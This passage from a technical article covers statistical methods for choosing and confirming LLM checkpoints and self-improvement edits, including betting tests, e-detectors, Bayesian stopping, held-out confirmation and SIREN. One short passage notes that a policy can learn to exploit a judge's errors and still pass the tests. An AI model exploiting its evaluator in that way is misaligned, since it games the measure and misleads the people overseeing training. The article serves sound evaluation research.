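Both PACE and the study by Hu and Tang edit prompts and score accuracy against known answers, without updating a model's weights or using a judge. An agent that rejects an edit loses almost nothing by going back to its old prompt, while a developer who rejects a checkpoint discards the training behind it. Hu and Tang's rewrites were also mostly harmful after the first round, whereas a training step usually helps until the run nears its peak. The results are therefore better evidence of how far reused scores drift than of which rule would produce the best trained model. Hu and Tang also corrected the scores by comparing the starting and current instructions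 on only 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### What breaks the guarantee

Ville's inequality needs every bet to be fair under the null hypothesis, given everything that came before it. Several common shortcuts break this condition.

The most common mistake is to test a candidate on the same prompts used to select it. Suppose a developer scores four equally good checkpoints, picks the one with the most wins and then runs the test on the same verdicts. The winner's curse can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to as much as 20%. Hu and Tang point out that PACE loses its formal guarantee in the same way if an agent chooses the best of several candidates before testing it, or reuses questions across rounds. ZayxShawn argues that testing each decision limits the damage in practice, but treats this as an empirical matter,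 not as part of the theorem.

The test is also invalid if the model depends on the prompts. *CELEUS* assumes that the model was fixed before the evaluator drew the pool. A developer breaks this assumption by reading a checkpoint's failures on some prompts, adding training data to fix them, and then testing on the same prompts. Prompts collected before training can still work if nothing in the run depended on them, which rules out public benchmarks that may have leaked into the training data.

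The developer also has to set each bet before seeing the verdict. Restarting with a wealth of 1 after a bad stretch gives the checkpoint another chance to pass by luck. With five attempts, each on new prompts, the false-positive rate can reach 23%. Near-duplicate prompts are also a problem, because a win on one version of a request makes a win on the next version more likely, even for a useless checkpoint. The developer should bet once on the combined result for each group of near-duplicates.

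These tests don't protect against a judge whose errors the policy has learned to exploit. In the invented run described earlier, people liked the last checkpoint less than the starting model, yet it would pass the betting test after about 20 comparisons.

### Many candidates

The union bound can extend the 5% limit to the whole run. If 20 candidates share the 5% equally, the wealth in each game has to reach 400 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, this only doubles the average number of comparisons, from 600 to 1,200 when the true win rate is 55%. The checkpoints can all use the same 1,200 or so prompts if they come from one planned run and don't depend on the readings.

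When the number of candidates isn't known in advance, the shares have to shrink as candidates are added. *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine, 2025) spreads its allowance over successive changes to an agent to limit the chance of accepting even one that doesn't help. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar scheme for an unlimited series of edits, but doesn't prove that the complete system is safe when the agent proposes its own edits. With the earlier shares of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, the twentieth candidate has to reach a threshold of 8,400, which takes about 1,800 comparisons on average if its true win rate is 55%.

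Avoiding even one error may be stricter than necessary. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) draws on methods that limit the expected share of acceptances that are false. One of them, e-BH, compares the final wealth of $K$ candidates and accepts the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which all $k$ have a wealth of at least $K/(k\alpha)$. With 20 checkpoints and α = 0.05, a candidate accepted alone needs a wealth of 400, but five accepted together need only 80 each. This works however the results are correlated, so it suits checkpoints judged on shared prompts. e-LOND, a related method, decides on each candidate as it arrives. The paper reports higher final scores than *SGM* and PACE.

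Reusing prompts requires further protection when later candidates depend on earlier results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the process that proposes changes only a pass-or-fail result for each one. Over 20 decisions, the process can then propose only about a million different candidates, one for each possible history of earlier decisions. Dividing the 5% among all of them raises the target to about 21 million.

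A candidate with a true win rate of 55% would still reach that threshold after about 3,400 comparisons on average, and the same prompts would serve all 20 rounds. Using 1,200 fresh prompts in each round would take 24,000 prompts. The reused set needs more judgments in total, about 68,000 if every candidate is this good, so it makes sense when prompts are scarce and judging is cheap. The guarantee also requires that the developer learn only a yes or no, without seeing the win rates or reading the answers.

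### Detecting a decline

A betting game can also test whether the latest checkpoint has become worse than an earlier one. The developer keeps the earlier checkpoint fixed, has the judge compare each new checkpoint with it on fresh prompts, and bets on the earlier one. But a game that starts too soon loses nearly all its wealth while the policy is still improving. Suppose new checkpoints win 55% of 253 decisive comparisons at each of ten looks. With λ = 0.1, the wealth falls to about $10^{-17}$. If the win rate then dropped to 45%, the wealth would take about 30 more looks to return to 1.

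E-detectors avoid this by starting a new game at every look. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, mention them as the version of e-processes for detecting change. One common form adds up the wealth of all the games so far:

$$M_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\,\prod_{i=j}^{t} L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the factor by which the comparisons at look $i$ multiply the wealth. Games that began during the improvement soon count for almost nothing, while those that began near the decline grow quickly. As long as no new checkpoint is worse than the earlier one, the average of $M_t$ rises by at most 1 per look. If the developer raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $c$, the chance of a false alarm in the first $T$ looks is therefore at most $T/c$. For a 5% limit over 20 looks, $c$ is 400.

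With 253 decisive comparisons per look and well-chosen bets, a sudden drop to a 40% win rate would usually trigger the alarm within two looks, and a drop to 45% within about five. A drop to 47% would take about 13 looks to detect, which is most of the run. E-detectors are therefore better at catching collapses than slow declines. A developer who wants to catch a small decline quickly needs many more prompts per look.

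### The Bayesian view of stopping

Many Bayesian statisticians think stopping early requires no correction. They start with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about the win rate, and update it with the data to get a posterior. If a checkpoint has won 60 of 100 decisive comparisons, the posterior is the same whether the developer planned 100 comparisons or stopped because the result looked good, an idea known as the Stopping Rule Principle.

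In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) uses the principle to justify optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. Optstop ends an evaluation when the credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than a width the user chooses. In nine tests with a width of 5 points, each with about 200 questions answered ten times, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The scores changed by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

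Stopping for precision is much safer than stopping for a good result, because the width of an interval depends far less on luck than its position does. But narrow intervals can still miss the true value more often than their stated probability implies. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to limited data, and says the package guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true value.

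de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept that stopping rules don't affect the posterior of someone who truly believes their prior. Their objection is that most people use a default prior chosen for convenience. For a coin's chance of heads, one popular default makes a value within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as likely as a value between 49% and 51%. Few developers would believe this about a checkpoint's win rate. The same default also changes with the stopping rule, so it can't support the claim that stopping rules are irrelevant.

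They showed the consequences in simulations that stopped when the odds in favour of an effect reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were correct on average, even with early stopping. When they fixed the effect at one plausible size instead, the odds were slightly wrong with a fixed number of observations and much too high with early stopping.

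A flat prior on the win rate causes a similar problem. The posterior probability that the checkpoint beats the reference is then almost the same as one minus an ordinary one-sided p-value. A developer who keeps judging until that probability reaches 95% will eventually stop, even if the checkpoint is exactly as good as the reference. Late checkpoints are often nearly equal to the reference, which weakens the Bayesian reply that exact equality almost never occurs under a flat prior.

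The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, connects the two approaches. De Heide and Grünwald explain that a Bayes factor keeps its false-positive limit under any stopping rule if the null hypothesis is a single value, such as a 50% win rate. In that case, it is an e-process. If the prior under the alternative is uniform over win rates from 50% to 100%, the Bayes factor equals the wealth of a developer who divides the starting stake evenly among all bets from λ = 0 to λ = 1. This Bayes factor takes about 240 comparisons to reach 20 when the checkpoint wins 60% of them, and about 1,120 when it wins 55%. With a poor prior, the test needs more comparisons, but its false-positive rate still can't exceed 5%.

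Decisions based directly on the posterior lack that protection, so they depend on how well the prior fits. The prior for Hu and Tang's Bayesian rule came from pilot runs with the same model and task, which is more information than most developers have. On school mathematics, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the rule ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance.

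## Confirming the chosen checkpoint and reporting its win rate

The win rates used to choose a checkpoint for release are a poor estimate of its true win rate, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for scores that were high by chance. A new test avoids this problem if the developer decides on the checkpoint, its sampling settings, the judge and its instructions, the tie rule and the number of prompts before running it.

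### What unused prompts remove and what they leave

Let $J$ be the chosen checkpoint. The choice depends on the selection prompts. If the confirmation prompts are a separate random draw, their verdicts have no connection with the luck that made $J$ win, so for any checkpoint $j$ that the developer might have picked,

$$E\left[\hat w_{\text{confirm}} \mid J = j\right] = w_j.$$

This holds no matter how many times the developer checked the win rate earlier or what stopping rule they used. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is also valid, because the developer fixed the number of prompts in advance.

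The confirmed win rate still contains sampling error and all of the judge's bias. Correcting that bias takes human labels on the chosen checkpoint's own answers. Confirmation also can't improve the choice of checkpoint, because it only measures the one the developer picked, even if that one is mediocre.

A set of prompts can confirm only one checkpoint, because a developer who dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same prompts is now using them for selection. With three equally good candidates, 2,000 prompts each and independent errors, reporting the best of the three results overstates the win rate by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

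The same prompt can appear in both the selection and held-out sets even when they are stored in separate files. Hu and Tang separated their held-out questions by identification number, then found that 12 questions in one dataset also appeared word for word in the pool used for selection and feedback. At most two of the 600 held-out questions were affected in any run, and removing all 12 changed none of the main conclusions. People often send the same request, so a developer who takes prompts from user logs should search for near-duplicates before splitting the prompts.

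### Dividing 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons with the starting model.

| Stage | Checkpoints | New prompts for each | Comparisons | Standard error of one reading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 3.2 |
| Compare the finalists | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 |
| Confirm the winner | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

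The checkpoints in a stage share prompts, so the plan needs 3,250 different prompts.

Judging every checkpoint on 500 prompts and reporting the highest score tends to overstate the win rate. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is about 4.2 points too high on average, so a run that didn't improve the model would appear to have a 54% win rate against the starting model.

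Setting aside 2,000 comparisons for confirmation doesn't make the choice worse. Suppose the true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and results on shared prompts have a correlation of 0.5. The best checkpoint should then be 3.7 points above average in expectation. The developer ends up with a checkpoint about 3 points above average under the staged plan, compared with 2.9 under the alternative. Screening keeps the developer from using comparisons on 17 checkpoints that are unlikely to win.

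The first comparison can still eliminate the best checkpoint. If one checkpoint is 3 points better than 19 equal others, it falls outside the top three after 250 prompts about 40% of the time. Keeping six finalists and testing each on 500 prompts nearly halves that risk but makes the second comparison noisier. With either number of finalists, the developer finds the best checkpoint a little over half the time.

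The winner's reading from the second stage is also too high, by up to 1.3 points if the three finalists are equal. Pooling it with the confirmation reading would reduce the typical error from 1.1 points to just under 1. But it would also bring back a bias of up to 0.45 points, always in the developer's favour, so the headline result should be the confirmation reading alone.

With 2,000 prompts, a one-sided 5% test detects a true win rate of 52.8% against the starting model 80% of the time. To test separately whether choosing a checkpoint was worthwhile, the judge also has to compare the chosen checkpoint with the final one. On the same 2,000 prompts, this takes another 2,000 comparisons and has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the developer can run only 2,000 comparisons in total, they can use 1,000 prompts for each question, with standard errors of 1.6 points.

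*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes a method that uses earlier results to choose which model to test next, instead of testing in fixed stages. The method predicts missing scores from patterns across models and prompts, then uses measured scores to correct the predictions and keep the estimates unbiased. Its intervals are for a model's average score on a fixed pool of prompts, so a claim about new prompts must also account for the uncertainty from sampling that pool.

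### When fewer looks or the final checkpoint will do

If a developer commits to the final checkpoint before the run, its measured win rate needs no correction for the winner's curse. The developer can use all 10,000 comparisons on that one model, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points. In the supervised fine-tuning runs described earlier, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy gained almost nothing over keeping the last one, so for runs like those, committing in advance is the better use of the budget.

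Some preference training runs peak early and then get much worse, so the final checkpoint needs a check first. The judge can compare it directly with a checkpoint from the middle of the run. If the final checkpoint wins only 46% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, its win rate is 2.5 standard errors below 50%, which is a good reason to look at the other saved checkpoints. If it does at least about as well as the middle checkpoint, looking at 18 more is unlikely to gain much.

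Judging fewer checkpoints is often enough even when the win rate peaks during the run. Suppose it rises by 6 points to a smooth peak halfway through and then falls by 6. A developer who judges every fourth checkpoint of 20 will have one within two places of the peak, and its win rate will be less than 0.3 points below the best. Judging those five on 1,000 prompts each leaves 5,000 comparisons for confirmation, which lowers the final standard error to 0.7 points. This reasoning fails if the win rate suddenly jumps or collapses between judged checkpoints, but a developer who saved the others can judge more of them around the change.

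### Shrinking a reading without new prompts

Sometimes there are no unused prompts, or only the old verdicts survive. The developer can then pull the chosen reading towards the average of all the candidates, as with checkpoint 7 of the invented run:

$$\tilde w_k = \bar r + h\,(r_k - \bar r), \qquad h = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of a high reading that is real, and $\tau$ and $s$ are defined as in the earlier tables on the winner's curse. Hu and Tang derive the formula from the same model, with normally distributed true values and errors that are partly shared. Under that model, a candidate's expected true lead over the average, given all the readings, is $h$ times its measured lead. Because this holds for every candidate, it also holds for the one with the highest reading.

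For example, suppose 20 checkpoints are screened on 250 prompts, and their measured win rates average 58%, with a high of 64%. If the variance of these win rates is 9 and errors specific to each checkpoint contribute 5, then $h$ is (9 − 5)/9 = 4/9, and the estimate for the top checkpoint is 58 + 4/9 × 6 = 60.7%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the confirmation test. Most of the 2.7 points comes from the error the checkpoints share, since an unusually favourable set of prompts raises all their win rates and therefore the average.

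The model fits checkpoints only loosely, because early ones are usually worse. It therefore makes more sense to pull the win rates of late checkpoints towards a fitted curve, or towards the average of their neighbours, than towards the average of the whole run. A single collapsed checkpoint distorts the correction in the same way as early ones. Hu and Tang saw this effect when a few rewritten instructions were disastrous.

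They also tested how well each way of reporting a gain works over a complete self-improvement run. The table gives each method's average bias and typical (root-mean-square) error, in points.

| Estimate of the gain | Bias, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 16 | Bias, 256 selection questions | Typical error, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
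| The same, shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, shrinkage nearly removed the average bias, but the average error for particular combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The right-hand columns show that when the loop had selected on 256 questions, a fresh test on 64 was unbiased but further off, on average, than the biased score it was meant to replace. A confirmation set should therefore be at least as large as the sets used for selection, and preferably several times larger.

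The resampling correction of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, can also be used when only old verdicts are available. They tested it on 14 leaderboards by choosing the winner on half the tasks and re-scoring it on the other half. The correction cut the average size of the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It did worst on a benchmark with only 50 tasks, where the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before correction and 3.2 points too high after. It also treats the existing answers and verdicts as fixed, so it doesn't account for the noise from generating or judging the answers again.

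### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method called SIREN. SIREN is meant for teams that search over prompts or programs, but could be applied to checkpoints.

1. The team finishes its search, freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half, and measures every candidate on both.
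3. It turns the scores $S_k$ from the scoring half into weights, $q_k = e^{S_k/T}/\sum_l e^{S_l/T}$. A lower "temperature" $T$ puts more weight on the leader.
4. It averages the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.
6. For the interval, it estimates how much each item contributed to the result, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It multiplies these contributions, measured from their average, by random normal numbers, 2,000 times over, and uses the spread of the totals.

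This last step, called a multiplier bootstrap, accounts for the uncertainty in the selection without repeating the search.

The weights are soft to handle near ties. If a rule keeps only the highest candidate, a single item can change which of two nearly tied candidates it keeps, and the usual statistical approximations fail. In simulations with near ties, intervals based on the single highest candidate covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

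But soft weights change SIREN's target to the expected score of a rule that picks a candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities. In the main experiments, scores ran from 0 to 1 and $T$ was 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Three checkpoints with win rates of 62%, 60% and 58% would get weights of 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%, and the target would be 60.03%. A developer who releases the first checkpoint wants to know that checkpoint's own win rate, which is 62%. Setting $T$ to 0.01 would raise the target to 61.7%, but small changes in the scores would then change the weights a lot, which is the problem soft weights were meant to solve.

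This difference explains much of SIREN's apparent advantage. The experiments used 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. In mathematics, after a random search over prompts, the highest score on the evaluation pool was on average 3.06 points above SIREN's target, while SIREN's estimate almost exactly matched it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps mix estimation error with the difference between the two rules. When they compared each method with its own target on new data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method gave the correct answer on whether tuning had beaten the default in 165 of 176 cases.

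SIREN is therefore better suited to judging a shortlist, or comparing the shortlists from two recipes, than to reporting on a released model. Its guarantee also treats the finished search as fixed, so it doesn't cover how much the results would vary if the team trained again. A team with an unused pool and one model to release can just test that model on the whole pool.

### Replacing a lucky incumbent

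After choosing a checkpoint, a team often trains it further and asks whether the new version is better. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that the results used to choose the checkpoint can be useful in this comparison. The measured gain is the new version's score minus the chosen checkpoint's score, so any luck that raised the chosen checkpoint's score lowers the measured gain. The inflated score would mislead a reader about how good the chosen checkpoint is, but it also makes the team less likely to adopt a new version that is no better.

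Reusing old results also requires fewer new evaluations per pair. A paired test on new prompts needs answers from both models, while a test on the selection prompts needs new answers only from the update. With 256 new evaluations, the team gets 256 pairs by reusing old results, compared with 128 on new prompts.

The test counts repairs, which are prompts where the incumbent failed and the update succeeds, and regressions, where the reverse happens. With $b$ repairs and $c$ regressions, the team accepts the update if

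$$p(b,c) = 2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r} \le 0.05.$$

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which calculates the probability that a fair coin would give at least that many heads. Five repairs with no regressions pass, with a probability of 3.1%, but four repairs with no regressions do not, at 6.3%.

Chen and Li prove that an update no better than its incumbent passes at most 5% of the time, whichever checkpoint won the selection. The proof looks only at prompts where one model succeeds and the other fails. Such a prompt is a repair if the update succeeds and a regression if the incumbent does. If the update is no better, each of these prompts is a repair with a probability of at most one half. If a regression had been a repair instead, the incumbent would have failed on that prompt and been less likely to be selected. Knowing that the incumbent won therefore can't make a large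 number of repairs more likely. The proof allows any correlation between checkpoints on the same prompt, which matters because versions of one model tend to fail together.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The prompts are independent draws from one source, and any new prompts come from the same source.
- Every score is a success or a failure. Verdicts from a judge that must pick a winner qualify, but ties counted as half do not.
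- The team selected the incumbent by the same score, taking the highest and breaking ties by a fixed order.
- The training recipe for each possible update was fixed without using the selection results.

Continuing a run on its planned schedule can satisfy the last condition. Adding data to fix the incumbent's failures on the selection prompts violates it, and so does testing one later checkpoint after another until one passes. Chen and Li give an exact example with 19 prompts and two updates that are no better than the incumbent. Either update alone passes 2.8% of the time, but the one that scored higher on those prompts passes 5.3% of the time. They also show that selecting the incumbent by a different, non-binary score can exceed the limit in the same way.

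The researchers tested the method on updates to models that classified bank customers' messages (48 experiments) or inflected words (64 experiments). They designed half of the updates to help and half to cause forgetting or overfitting. Each incumbent was the best of three checkpoints on 256 prompts.

| Task and test | Helpful updates accepted | Harmful updates accepted | Evaluations saved by stopping early |
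|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages, reused results | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 96 of 256 |
| Bank messages, new pairs only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 48 of 256 |
| Word inflection, reused results | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 46 of 334 |
| Word inflection, new pairs only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 26 of 334 |

The one "harmful" update that passed had gained 1.9 points on separate test prompts. Reuse did not clearly lead to better models. Compared with the test on new pairs, average accuracy with reuse was 0.23 points higher for bank messages and 0.22 points lower for word inflection, and both differences could be due to chance. The savings in testing were clearer. A prompt on which the incumbent succeeded can never become a repair, so after enough regressions the remaining results cannot make the update pass, and the team can stop testing without changing the decision.

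The incumbent's luck also blocks some real improvements. On average across the studies, reuse understated the update's gain by between 1.1 and 1.7 points. When all the pairs are reused and there are twice as many of them, an approximate calculation shows that reuse detects a gain more often only if this understatement is less than

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 29\%$$

of the gain. An understatement of 1.5 points is therefore worth accepting for a true gain of 6 points but not for one of 4. Updates late in preference training often gain less than either. Like PACE's, the 5% limit covers one decision and not a whole series of updates. And the test decides only whether to upgrade. A published win rate for the update still needs unused prompts.

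### What to report

Readers can't tell from a single win rate how the developer arrived at it. The following details let them interpret the number.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of looks, and of all candidates, including abandoned runs and other seeds | The highest of 300 readings overstates more than the highest of 20 |
| The stopping rule, and whether it was fixed in advance | Different rules pick different checkpoints from the same readings, and a reading that triggers a stop tends to be high |
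| Which prompts were reused, and for what | Models tuned on a set of prompts may suit those prompts better than new ones |
| The judge's exact version, instructions, answer order and tie rule, and whether it also supplied the reward | Any of these can move the win rate, and a reward judge shares the errors that training exploits |
| The final checkpoint's result on the same fresh prompts | This shows whether choosing a checkpoint gained anything |
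| The win rate on fresh prompts, with its interval and the number of prompts | This is the only reading free of selection bias |

Hu and Tang recommend reporting the held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection, because the gap between the two scores can be very large. They ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, on two classification tasks, starting from an already strong prompt. With 16 validation questions, the validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

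An interval from fresh prompts describes only one trained model. To claim that a training recipe works, the developer also has to repeat the run with other seeds, apply the same selection rule each time and report how much the results vary.

For the staged plan above, with a direct test against the final checkpoint and some human labels added, a full account fits in a short paragraph:

> Training ran to its planned end and produced 20 checkpoints. No other runs were considered. One fixed version of an open-weight judge, which supplied no training reward, made every comparison, with the responses in random order and without ties. It screened all 20 checkpoints on 250 prompts and compared the top three on 1,000 others. Checkpoint 14, which scored 62.4% in screening, won 57.3% of comparisons with the starting model on 2,000 unused prompts (95% interval 55.1 to 59.5). It won 51.2% of comparisons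 with the final checkpoint on the same prompts (49.0 to 53.4), so choosing it over the final checkpoint made no clear difference. On 200 of the unused prompts, chosen at random, people preferred checkpoint 14 to the starting model 54% of the time (47 to 61).
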